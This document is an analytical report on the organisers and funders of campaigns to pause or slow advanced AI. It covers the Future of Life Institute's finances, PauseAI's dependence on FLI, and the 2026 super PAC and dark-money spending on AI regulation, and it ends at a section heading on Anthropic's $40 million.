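# Who organises and funds campaigns to pause AI, and how to judge their motives

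## What the campaigns ask for and what is disputed about them

Campaigns to pause artificial intelligence (AI) try to make companies or governments halt, slow down or forbid work on the most capable AI systems. The first large one began in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model. Since then, charities, street protesters, academic researchers, trade unionists, YouTube creators and senior staff of AI companies have endorsed similar calls. Most of them fear that developers will lose control of what they build, especially if they build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

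A pause, or moratorium, is a halt in developing AI above some level of capability, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. Several of the best-known calls are for something else, so the wording of each is worth reading before asking who organises or funds it.

### The calls from 2023 to 2026

The first in the sequence was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 with staff in the US and Europe. FLI asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

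The pause that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for in its open letter was narrower than a ban on AI. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other research and products already on the market could carry on, and that very few developers were able to train a model covered by the pause. It suggests measuring a system's power by the computation used to train it. According to the FAQ, FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before its release and people maliciously added others' names.

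Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht and began holding street protests for a pause, the first outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The group wants a halt to what it calls "dangerous frontier AI" (frontier AI means the most capable current systems) until developers know how to build such systems safely. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) traced the group's name to the FLI letter and reported that FLI had become its largest single funder.

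The Future of Life Institute's next major call, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, dropped the six-month limit. It asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed among the signatories the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Russell disputed the word "ban". In a comment quoted by Gizmodo, he said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On the plain wording, Bloomberg's description is more accurate, because a prohibition with no end date is a ban for as long as it lasts, even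 if the conditions for lifting it are reasonable.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the superintelligence prohibition almost word for word, but as one of 33 principles. A coalition of churches, unions, conservative broadcasters and progressive groups wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The other principles cover subjects such as chatbots and children, the labelling of AI-generated content, legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives. A line above the list in the PDF edition (Future of Life Institute, 2026) states that signatories agree "with the spirit of" the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, endorsed that spirit and attached its own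 statement, mostly about labour rights. Signing the declaration is therefore weak evidence that a person or group wants superintelligence banned.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of AI companies signed in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down automated AI research. It argues that no company or country dares to slow down alone, but it does not ask anyone to pause. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them. He says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

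The most recent call comes from Team Human. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduced it in October as a public movement for an international agreement. Visitors to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* can sign a demand for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Under the accompanying plan, governments would track the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. The US, China and other major nations would accept a common speed limit, and a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that they keep to it.

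| Date | Call | Organiser | Demand | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | Future of Life Institute | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 |
| May 2023 | Founding of PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma | Halt dangerous frontier AI until it is safe | None: a protest group, not a petition |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until science and public agree | 71,390 or 134,015 |
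| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | FLI and a coalition | 33 principles, including the same prohibition | 908 people, 313 organisations |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of AI companies; the text names no organiser | Build the tools that a slowdown would need | 1,386 |
| October 2026 | Team Human | Online creators, with the Center for AI Safety | Slow down worldwide by treaty | Creators with over 300 million subscribers |

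The figures in the last column deserve some suspicion. FLI's main website lists 134,015 signatures for the superintelligence statement, while an undated count on the statement's own site gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The lower figure may be older. Ekō also runs a mass petition for the Pro-Human declaration, and Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) tells supporters that the drafters want "the largest public campaign on AI in history". Team Human's 300 million is the size of an audience, and subscribing to a video channel about machines or dinosaurs does not mean supporting a treaty. Apart from the Pro-Human declaration, the employees' letter has the smallest total of the individual petitions, but only people with inside knowledge could sign it.

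The demands also differ in what it would take for them to take effect and how they would end. A six-month pause expires automatically, and anyone who wants a longer one must win support for it again. A conditional prohibition lasts until someone certifies a scientific consensus. FLI's statement does not specify who would do this, so the prohibition could last for decades. A treaty would slow development without stopping it, but it would have no effect until rival governments had agreed on terms and a way to detect cheating. The employees' request would change the pace of AI only if governments later decided to use the tools.

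### The 2023 statement that asked for no pause

The table omits one famous text, the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that combines research with advocacy, published it on 30 May 2023 with hundreds of prominent signatories. The statement is one sentence long, and its main claim is that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

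The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) sets a priority but proposes no measure. A government could act on it by funding safety research, inspecting AI companies, or ordering a pause. CAIS said the statement was meant to make it easier to speak up about the most severe risks, and people who disagreed about policy could all sign a text that short. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. None of them had signed FLI's pause letter, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly criticised that letter weeks before. Counting everyone who signed the 2023 statement as a supporter of a pause would therefore include Altman. In its newsletter, CAIS describes the 2023 statement as acknowledging the risk of extinction, but uses the word "moratorium" for FLI's 2025 statement.

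The confusion is understandable because Bengio and Russell signed both of the 2023 texts, and campaigners for a slowdown, including Team Human, link to the CAIS sentence as support. The sentence does support their case as a premise, but many people accept that premise and want a different remedy.

### The other organisations

PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads from Berkeley, is separate from PauseAI. It holds lawful demonstrations and lobbies members of Congress. Two activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, started Stop AI in 2024 after leaving the PauseAI groups because they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI protests at AI companies' offices in San Francisco and has since removed both founders. ControlAI, a campaign group that began in London, presses lawmakers to support restrictions on superintelligence. The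 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, worked for most of its existence on the theory of controlling advanced AI and now argues for an international halt.

People confuse these groups with one another, which sometimes does harm. After a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026, reporters found that he had posted on PauseAI's public chat server and joined Stop AI's online forum. Both groups condemned the attack and denied that he had ever been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised them, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Her criticism is about the campaigns' effects, while the three accusations below are about their motives.

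### The accusations

Each campaign has an organiser who runs it, a sponsor who pays for it, signatories who lend it their names, and beneficiaries who gain if it succeeds. Different people may fill these roles. FLI organised the 2023 letter and sponsors PauseAI. Bengio advised on the letter and signed it. These facts don't show who would have benefited if the letter had succeeded.

Some critics call the campaigns astroturf, meaning that a sponsor runs or pays for them but makes them look like the independent action of ordinary people. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan newsletter article from The Dossier, makes this charge against Humans First, a group that courts conservatives. It calls the group "not a grassroots uprising against the AI behemoth" but the work of effective altruists, a movement whose members try to give money and effort where they will do the most good. The article alleges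 that two people incorporated the group without advertising that they worked at CAIS. If so, they hid a fact that supporters would have wanted to know. Corporate records can confirm or refute the allegation. Spending money openly is different, and FLI has not hidden its part in the movement. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, may be flattering the movement when he hails a "movement of ordinary Americans" in FLI's Pro-Human press release, but the same release announces FLI's own advertising campaign.

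Others allege a hidden agenda behind the stated fear. The Dossier calls Humans First "a censorship vehicle", which would make it a front group, an organisation that hides whose interests it serves. On the left, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have suggested that futurist ideologies lie behind the extinction warnings. Gebru also thinks the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI is already doing. These charges are harder to test than astroturfing because purposes, unlike payments, often leave no record.

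The remaining accusation is that the campaigns help leading companies by holding back their rivals. This is usually called regulatory capture, which means that rules are shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, argued in October 2023 that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

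How plausible this suspicion is depends heavily on the demand. The pause proposed in FLI's 2023 letter would have hurt the leader, OpenAI, by stopping it from building a successor to GPT-4, but it would also have stopped everyone else from overtaking GPT-4. FLI's staff assured readers that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which implies that the leader would have kept its position. But Altman did not sign the letter, and Elon Musk did, in the same month that he registered xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. The challenger could as easily be seen as the beneficiary. An indefinite ban on superintelligence looks worse for the leading companies, since it forbids what several of them say they are trying to build. The Pro-Human coalition also added a clause against companies having "undue influence over rules that govern them". The suspicion is best supported by *Pacing the Frontier*,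 in which executives ask for an arrangement that could one day bind their competitors along with themselves.

### Who paid, who believes it, and whether it is true

The accusations mix three questions that need different evidence. Accounts and contracts can show who paid for a campaign. Evidence of whether speakers believe what they say comes from their conduct, their private remarks and what they are willing to give up. Whether advanced AI is dangerous is a question of computer science and politics that a list of donors can't settle.

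Who funds a claim, whether the speaker believes it and whether it is true are separate questions. A billionaire may pay a sincere activist to repeat a mistake, and a cynical executive may say something true because it is profitable. When company leaders began calling for a slowdown in September 2026, Evan Greer, the director of a digital rights group, separated motive from truth in Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," Greer said, but also argued that the technology is dangerous and needs strict regulation. People can also sincerely hold a belief that they know may be wrong. FLI's staff, for example, wrote in 2023 that they might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive.

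Rejecting a claim solely because of where it comes from is the genetic fallacy. Motives still matter to listeners who cannot check a claim and have to rely on the speaker's word, as most voters and legislators do with AI. These listeners can look for a conflict of interest, which is a stake that could bias a speaker's judgement, whether or not it does. Amodei has one when he signs a letter about the pace of his own industry, and so do many people who oppose the pause campaigns. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the US stock market that depends on the AI boom at roughly 40%, so an investor who calls the campaigns a racket may have a pension that depends heavily on that boom.

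## Charity accounts and grant records

Documents can often show who paid for a campaign, but most appear long after the payments were made, and few name the donors. The main American record is the Form 990, an annual return that nonprofits file with the tax authority and must make public. It covers income, spending, assets, senior staff pay, grants to other organisations and transactions with related organisations. Charities list their large donors on an attachment called Schedule B, but the public version omits the names. In a 2022 return that the data vendor Siviq reproduces, every field for a contributor's name, address and gift contains the word "restricted".

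A Form 990 can also be filed almost two years after the events it covers. According to another vendor, Cause IQ, the tax authority received the Future of Life Foundation's 2022 return on 17 November 2023. A gift made in January 2022 would not have appeared in the filings for 22 months.

Audited accounts often come sooner and explain more. Outside accountants check a sample of the records and judge whether the figures give a fair picture. The notes describe transactions with related organisations and any heavy reliance on one donor, though they don't have to name the donor. Accountants signed the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 on 16 June 2026, and the institute (FLI) filed them with the German parliament's lobby register.

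A funder's grant database lists the recipient, amount and purpose of grants, but the funder decides what to publish. Commercial databases that copy tax returns also introduce errors. For example, Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* dates a $162,587,667 grant to 2025, but the recipient reported a grant of exactly that amount for 2022.

Voluntary donor pages are the most up-to-date source and the only one that routinely names donors. *Funders*, the donor page of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, already includes a gift from October 2026 but leaves out anything below $70,000. Nobody audits such pages, and they may omit non-cash support. PauseAI, for example, reports a grant of Google advertising worth $10,000 a month, which its donor page does not count. Google routinely gives charities free advertising, so the grant is not evidence that Google wants a pause, especially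 since PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind's offices.

### Musk's pledge and Buterin's tokens

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was a small charity for its first six years. In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, which FLI's *Finances* page describes as seed funding for the first academic grant programme in AI safety. Tax returns show that the money arrived slowly, if all of it passed through FLI. According to the Form 990 data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, contributions from all donors were $2.1 million in 2015, and their cumulative total did not reach $10 million until 2018. Musk later signed the pause letter, but his pledge came eight years earlier and was for research, so it is poor evidence that he paid for the letter.

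In May 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a donation that changed FLI. The makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him a huge quantity of their tokens as a publicity stunt, and he gave some of them to FLI. Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, reported that FLI put the donation's final value at $665.8 million. FLI had started 2021 with $2.4 million.

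That figure was the value of the tokens when FLI received them, and FLI never had that much to spend. ProPublica's data show a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. Investments lost a further $150.8 million in 2022, according to FLI's *Statements of Financial Position*. FLI had therefore lost about $274 million of the original value, not counting its spending, by the time Bordelon described a half-billion-dollar "war chest" in March 2024.

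### Why FLI's balance sheet is nearly empty

At the end of 2025 FLI had total assets of $5.7 million, enough for about six weeks at that year's rate of spending. Someone who had read about the large Buterin gift might think from this figure that the money had disappeared.

Most of the money left FLI in 2022, when it made grants of $372.7 million. The largest grant that other records confirm was $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation. Another $25 million established the Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organisations. That leaves about $185 million. FLI's spokesman, Ben Cumming, told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets, so the fund is the most likely destination for much of the remainder.

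The Lightcone Foundation is legally separate from FLI, but the same people run it. Its first return, in Siviq's copy, lists four directors: Max Tegmark (the physicist who co-founded FLI), his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn. All four also sat on FLI's five-member board. Lightcone had no employees, and at the end of 2022 it held $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities. All the contributions it received that year came from related organisations.

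Since then, Lightcone has been FLI's main funder. Its grants to FLI listed in Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* include one of $4.25 million and one of $21.05 million. Kindora dates both to 2026, which cannot be right because the return is already on file, but the sums closely match FLI's income for 2023 and 2024, which suggests they were paid in those years. For 2025, FLI's auditors list $45.2 million from Lightcone among related-party transactions.

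| Year | Contributions to FLI | From Lightcone | FLI's spending | Grants within spending | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5m | None | $16.1m | Not broken out | $537.2m |
| 2022 | $0.02m | None | $379.0m | $372.7m | $11.8m |
| 2023 | $4.9m | $4.25m (inferred) | $16.3m | $9.2m | $1.8m |
| 2024 | $21.1m | $21.05m (inferred) | $17.4m | $7.3m | $6.3m |
| 2025 | $45.2m | $45.2m | $46.2m | $26.7m | $5.7m |

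Interest and dividends added less than $200,000 a year from 2023. The grants figure for 2023 comes from the Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. An earlier statement gave $9.9 million for grants and a correspondingly lower figure for other programmes.

The donor that supplied 99% of FLI's revenue in 2025, according to the auditors, is almost certainly Lightcone, in effect FLI's own endowment, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. All other donors together gave $36,821. On its *Finances* page, FLI reports more than 1,800 donations since its founding "from a wide range of donors". That may well be accurate as a count of gifts, but it gives a misleading idea of where the money comes from. FLI also explains there that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between income and spending in 2025, without naming Lightcone. The gap in the audited accounts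 is only $0.8 million, but the explanation makes sense if one treats Lightcone's grant as a withdrawal from savings, which is the more honest way to see it.

These figures also allow a partial check on a promise by Future of Life Institute staff that FLI accepts nothing from Big Tech, from companies trying to build human-level AI (they name Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI) or from any government. Schedule B would not reveal a breach, because its names are secret. But once Lightcone's grants are subtracted, all other donors together can have given FLI at most about $625,000 in 2023, $87,000 in 2024 and $37,000 in 2025. In 2022, the last full year before the pause letter, FLI took in $21,898 from everyone. A company could have given to Lightcone after 2022, but there is no sign of that. On these numbers, Buterin's 2021 donation paid for FLI's campaigns.

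The one real gap in these records comes from donor-advised funds, which are accounts inside a larger charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money but still advises on grants, which the charity makes in its own name. Lightcone's 2022 return reports a $10 million payment to such an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose spending Lightcone "closely advises and monitors". Kindora lists two more payments from Lightcone to the same foundation, of $8.5 million and $2.25 million, and $10 million from FLI in support of its mission. Outsiders cannot match grants from these accounts to FLI unless somebody announces them. Cumming called the structure a "routine setup for nonprofits managing large resources". It is routine, but a list of FLI's published grants may therefore understate what its directors support.

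Tax returns and audits also show what FLI's leaders earn. Aguirre received $474,839 in 2024, and a related organisation paid Tegmark $457,840. In 2025 FLI paid one board member $470,826 in salary and another $333,185 in consulting fees. These salaries give the directors a reason to keep the charity going, but little reason to prefer a ban on superintelligence to a milder cause, because the endowment would cover their pay whatever FLI campaigned for.

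### Buterin's objection

Buterin dislikes what FLI has done with the money. On 13 March 2026 he published a long post on X explaining why. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* quotes him as saying that people kept "connecting me to various policy actions that they [FLI] take".

According to *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026), Buterin thought the market for Shiba Inu was so thin that FLI would get only $10 million to $25 million for its tokens before the price collapsed, but it got about $500 million. Nobody can check what he expected, but the $500 million figure is reasonably close to the one in the tax return, where the booked value minus the loss on sales is about $542 million.

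Ergin reports in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI's Shift In Strategy And $500M Donation* that FLI had shown Buterin a plan covering biosecurity, nuclear war, AI and the promotion of peace. FLI later turned to cultural and political campaigning because, it told him, human-level AI was approaching fast and somebody had to counter the technology companies' lobbyists. Buterin replied that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" easily backfires and can solve problems "in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile". He feared that governments would ban open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, while exempting their own security agencies, which he thinks may be among the most dangerous users. He prefers to fund defences that need no enforcement, such as air filtration, secure hardware and early detection of pandemics, and had recently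 committed about $40 million to such work.

He shares much of FLI's fear and disagrees with FLI mostly about the remedy. In 2023 he wrote that AI could become "the new apex species on the planet", and in the 2026 post he praised the Pro-Human declaration for uniting people of different religions and ideologies.

The episode is strong evidence against one version of the charge that billionaires run these campaigns. Buterin is FLI's largest donor by far. He gave without conditions, has no seat on the board, and raised his objections with FLI several times, but FLI carried on. He had a motive to distance himself from FLI, since many of his admirers in cryptocurrency hate regulation. That might affect how he describes the disagreement, but it would not explain why FLI spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a strategy he opposes.

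FLI's five directors have a great deal of control, even though the donor has none. A campaign that depends on members' subscriptions has to cut back when members lose faith in it, but FLI could go on lobbying and advertising for years without persuading anyone. People who worry about unaccountable money in politics therefore still have reason to, even though FLI doesn't fit the usual picture of a tycoon giving instructions.

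### PauseAI's dependence on FLI

PauseAI has no endowment. Its donor page, as of December 2025, listed about €715,000 in contributions since 2023, of which €422,961 (59%) came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The three largest donors gave 84% of the total, and all other donors gave about €114,000.

PauseAI announced FLI's support in a September 2025 newsletter and advertised four paid jobs, including a policy director and leaders for the British and French chapters. By then the group was more than two years old, with over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. FLI gave it more than all other donors combined, though the contribution was less than 2% of FLI's grants in 2025. FLI and Lightcone have together given about $16 million to the Improve the News Foundation, a news-comparison project that Tegmark founded.

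By mid-2026 PauseAI was running out of money again. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes warned that its funds would last until October. They asked for $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to grow as planned, partly to hire a fundraiser so that PauseAI would never again be "one grant away from closing".

The same appeal gives PauseAI's total budget since 2023 as less than $600,000, but the donor page lists €715,000 in gifts, worth more than $800,000 at the December 2025 exchange rate. Part of the difference is probably unspent cash, since four months of money at the survival rate would be about $100,000. The other $100,000 or more may have gone to national groups or volunteers, since PauseAI makes small grants of its own, or the two figures may cover different things. Neither figure comes from an audit.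 The first annual report of PauseAI's Dutch foundation, covering February 2024 to December 2025, should explain the difference. PauseAI promised in its *Legal Information* to publish it within six months of the end of that period. Until someone reconciles the two totals, the 59% is best read as FLI's share of reported gifts, since its share of PauseAI's spending could be higher or lower.

The national groups keep separate accounts. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), published on 12 May, records a $200,000 grant to Holly Elmore's organisation for public awareness and community building. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore writes that she started with gifts from individuals of about $400 to $10,000 and a grant from a fund called Lightspeed. PauseAI UK reported that it had raised £13,000 from individuals over two months and had about three months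 of funding left.

So FLI can probably decide whether PauseAI keeps its paid staff. That gives it leverage, and a group in PauseAI's position would hesitate to attack FLI in public. The accounts don't show whether FLI has used this leverage. The best available test is whether PauseAI changed its demands after receiving the money.

The newsletter that announced FLI's funding also announced that PauseAI was deleting one word, "temporary", from its call for a pause. A month later, FLI published its own call for an open-ended prohibition. PauseAI explained that some people had taken "temporary" to mean that the safety problem would soon be solved. The statement included the safety condition for ending the pause both before and after the edit, and the group has wanted a global pause from the start. On balance, the edit looks like a minor clarification rather than a result of the funding, despite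 the timing.

There are better reasons to doubt that PauseAI is a front for FLI. PauseAI came within months of closing while FLI was spending $46 million a year, and a sponsor that wanted a convincing fake movement would be unlikely to let that happen. Accounts also leave out unpaid work, so they overstate the sponsor's role in a group that runs largely on volunteers. Maxime Fournes, the appeal's co-author, worked full-time for two years without pay, and the 300 people who marched in London in February 2026 do not appear in any accounts. Still, PauseAI's staff, conferences and European expansion owe a lot to one donor, and a politician who receives its campaign emails is entitled to know that. PauseAI itself told its followers about the funding, which an astroturf operation would have avoided.

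Most of PauseAI's reported funding came from FLI, and nearly all of FLI's came from Buterin. He warns against well-funded political campaigns, which makes the idea of donor control seem even less plausible.

### MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI

The other campaigning organisations have drawn on different donors, mostly before they took up their present causes. In 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received a two-year grant of $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2021 MIRI announced a cryptocurrency gift of about $15.6 million from a supporter it did not name, and another of about $4.4 million from Buterin. All this money came before MIRI began campaigning for a halt, so the donors cannot have given it to fund that campaign, although it helped keep the organisation running until then.

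Open Philanthropy also gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10 million in 2022 and 2023. The center received another $6.5 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in the months before FTX collapsed, and the managers of the bankrupt company later went to court for records of the payments. Most of the money from these two funders reached the center before its 2023 statement on extinction, and all of it arrived well before the center helped launch Team Human. The payments therefore show who funded the center's growth but little about who is paying for the call for a slowdown.

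ControlAI is harder to assess from filings, because British companies and charities generally don't list their donors in their published accounts. Unless ControlAI or its funders disclose the donations, the public record can show how much money it has but little about where the money came from.

### Funders with a stake in Anthropic

Two of the best-known funders of AI safety work have also invested in Anthropic, one of the companies that a pause would restrain. One of them, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also invested in DeepMind. He has donated to FLI and has sat on its board since its founding. Bordelon reported that in late 2023 Tallinn said safety research was "not going to be there in time" and that he would put more effort into regulation, perhaps by hiring lobbyists. FLI says Tallinn votes as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the rest.

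Tallinn's investment could give him a financial reason to support some of FLI's policies and oppose others. FLI has lobbied for governments to license AI development. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Bordelon that licensing and limits on open-source models could lock in the advantages of leading firms. An Anthropic shareholder might profit from that, but would more likely lose money from a prohibition on superintelligence. FLI has moved from demanding licensing towards demanding a prohibition, which is evidence against the view that Tallinn's shares explain its behaviour.

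In its return for 2022, Lightcone reported that no conflicts of interest came up that year. This was the assessment of its own directors, who included Tallinn. The return lists $11.6 million of equity in private companies without naming them, so readers cannot tell from it whether FLI's endowment had a stake in any AI firm.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Coefficient Giving, has a similar investment, but Coefficient is not known to have funded any of the PauseAI groups. It is probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Its gift of $22.7 million to Epoch AI in October 2026 was more than 35 times what PauseAI reports having spent in three years. Coefficient gave FLI about $1.9 million in earlier years, when FLI was mainly a research funder. FLI has also paid $161,865 to Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, for a fellowship programme.

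Moskovitz may be withholding money from pause campaigns to protect his Anthropic shares, and doing so is consistent with his financial interest. But many funders without such shares don't fund these campaigns either. In her appeal for votes, Elmore observed that PauseAI US, as a political organisation, falls outside the rules of many common charitable funders. A grant-maker may also think that a pause is unachievable, or that street protest would harm its relations with governments. Tallinn has the same kind of investment as Moskovitz, yet he helps to direct a charity that pays for protests. Two people are a tiny sample, but they are enough to show that owning Anthropic shares does not determine which side a donor takes.

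Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 made many more people rich enough to become significant donors, including employees who worry about the technology they build. FLI says it refuses money from AI companies, but its wording does not mention their staff. PauseAI UK accepts gifts from people whose names it withholds from the public, partly to accommodate donors who work at AI companies and fear retaliation. It asks anyone who gives more than £10,000 about major financial interests in AI, and its board must approve the donation. These checks may protect the group from manipulation, but outsiders have to trust the board. American charities' returns for 2026 will mostly appear in the second half of 2027, without donors' names, so for the next year the public will learn about gifts from Anthropic's staff only if the donors or recipients announce them.

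## Election and lobbying filings

Political committees in the US must name their donors within months of a gift, which charities never have to do. Both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, so their filings are a good record of who funds each side. The safety side backed candidates who favour regulation, a much milder demand than a pause.

### What a super PAC has to report

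Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates. A super PAC reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) at least every quarter in an election year. It must itemise its payments and list everyone who gives more than $200 in a year, with their address, employer and occupation. When it buys advertising for or against a candidate, it files a separate notice, often within a day or two.

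Leading the Future is the AI industry's main super PAC, and its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) is a typical filing. It covers the PAC's first months, from August to December 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the form attributes equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. The report includes an $89,000 bill for polling and even $29.17 of bank interest, but it leaves out Anna Brockman's occupation, since a committee only has to make its "best efforts" to find out donors' occupations.

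The advertising notices record which candidate a super PAC supported or opposed, but not what policy it wanted in return. To learn whether the money was meant to support a pause, a reader has to read the filings alongside the committee's stated aims.

### How a nonprofit hides the first giver

Dark money is political spending whose original donors nobody has to disclose. It usually passes through a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may campaign on policy and, within limits, in elections. A donor gives to the nonprofit, which gives to a super PAC, and the super PAC truthfully reports the nonprofit as its donor. The nonprofit's public tax return, like a charity's, omits donors' names, so neither filing identifies the original donor.

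The clearest case in AI politics is on the safety side, where Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, supports three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan. Transformer, a publication on AI politics, runs a tracker built from FEC data. Its *Jobs and Democracy PAC* page shows that the Democratic PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September 2026, including $15.4 million from Public First Action. The Republican PAC got $7.9 million of its $8.4 million from the same nonprofit, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. The bipartisan PAC raised $4.9 million, mostly from individuals, and passed most of it to the other two, according to Transformer's *Public First*.

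Excluding these internal transfers, the three super PACs raised about $29.7 million, 82% of it from a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. By contrast, Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave about 99% of the recorded outside donations to Leading the Future and its affiliated super PACs. The industry's network was therefore much more open about who funded its super PACs.

Leading the Future was less open in other ways. Its 501(c)(4), Build American AI, also ran hidden advertising. In October the network began running advertisements through a new super PAC, Building the Future. Transformer's *Building the Future* records $2.5 million spent on a single Senate candidate, and on 1 December, four weeks after the vote, it still showed no donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, attributes the new super PAC to the same core backers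 as Leading the Future, which is likely but not yet confirmed by filings.

The network's payments are also hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) Intercept analysis of both networks' spending. A watchdog alleges that this routing breaks the disclosure rules. The allegation concerns which suppliers finally received the money, but the main donors are known.

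### Leading the Future's $140 million

The industry network's most quoted fundraising total is almost twice what its filings show. Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Its FEC reports through the end of March show $75.5 million. Of that, $75.1 million came from donations, including a second $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz in February, and the rest was interest.

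Leading the Future seems to have raised little after March 2026. Its *FEC Form 3X* (2026) lists $51.1 million in hand on 31 March. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), the group then sent $10 million to each of its party arms and finished June with $31.5 million, so large new gifts in that period are unlikely. Citation Needed's later count for the whole network is $80.8 million, but the donors it lists gave only about $75.9 million. The difference of about $5 million matches a transfer from Leading the Future to its Democratic arm, which the tracker probably counted twice.

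That leaves about $64 million unexplained. Some of it may be pledges that donors had not yet paid, and some may have gone to Build American AI. Leading the Future also had a reason to announce the largest figure it could defend, because a huge fund can frighten legislators before anyone spends it. Sledge describes the group's model as building up such a fund to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones. Public records confirm a little over half of the $140 million, so the full figure is best treated as the group's own claim.

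### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

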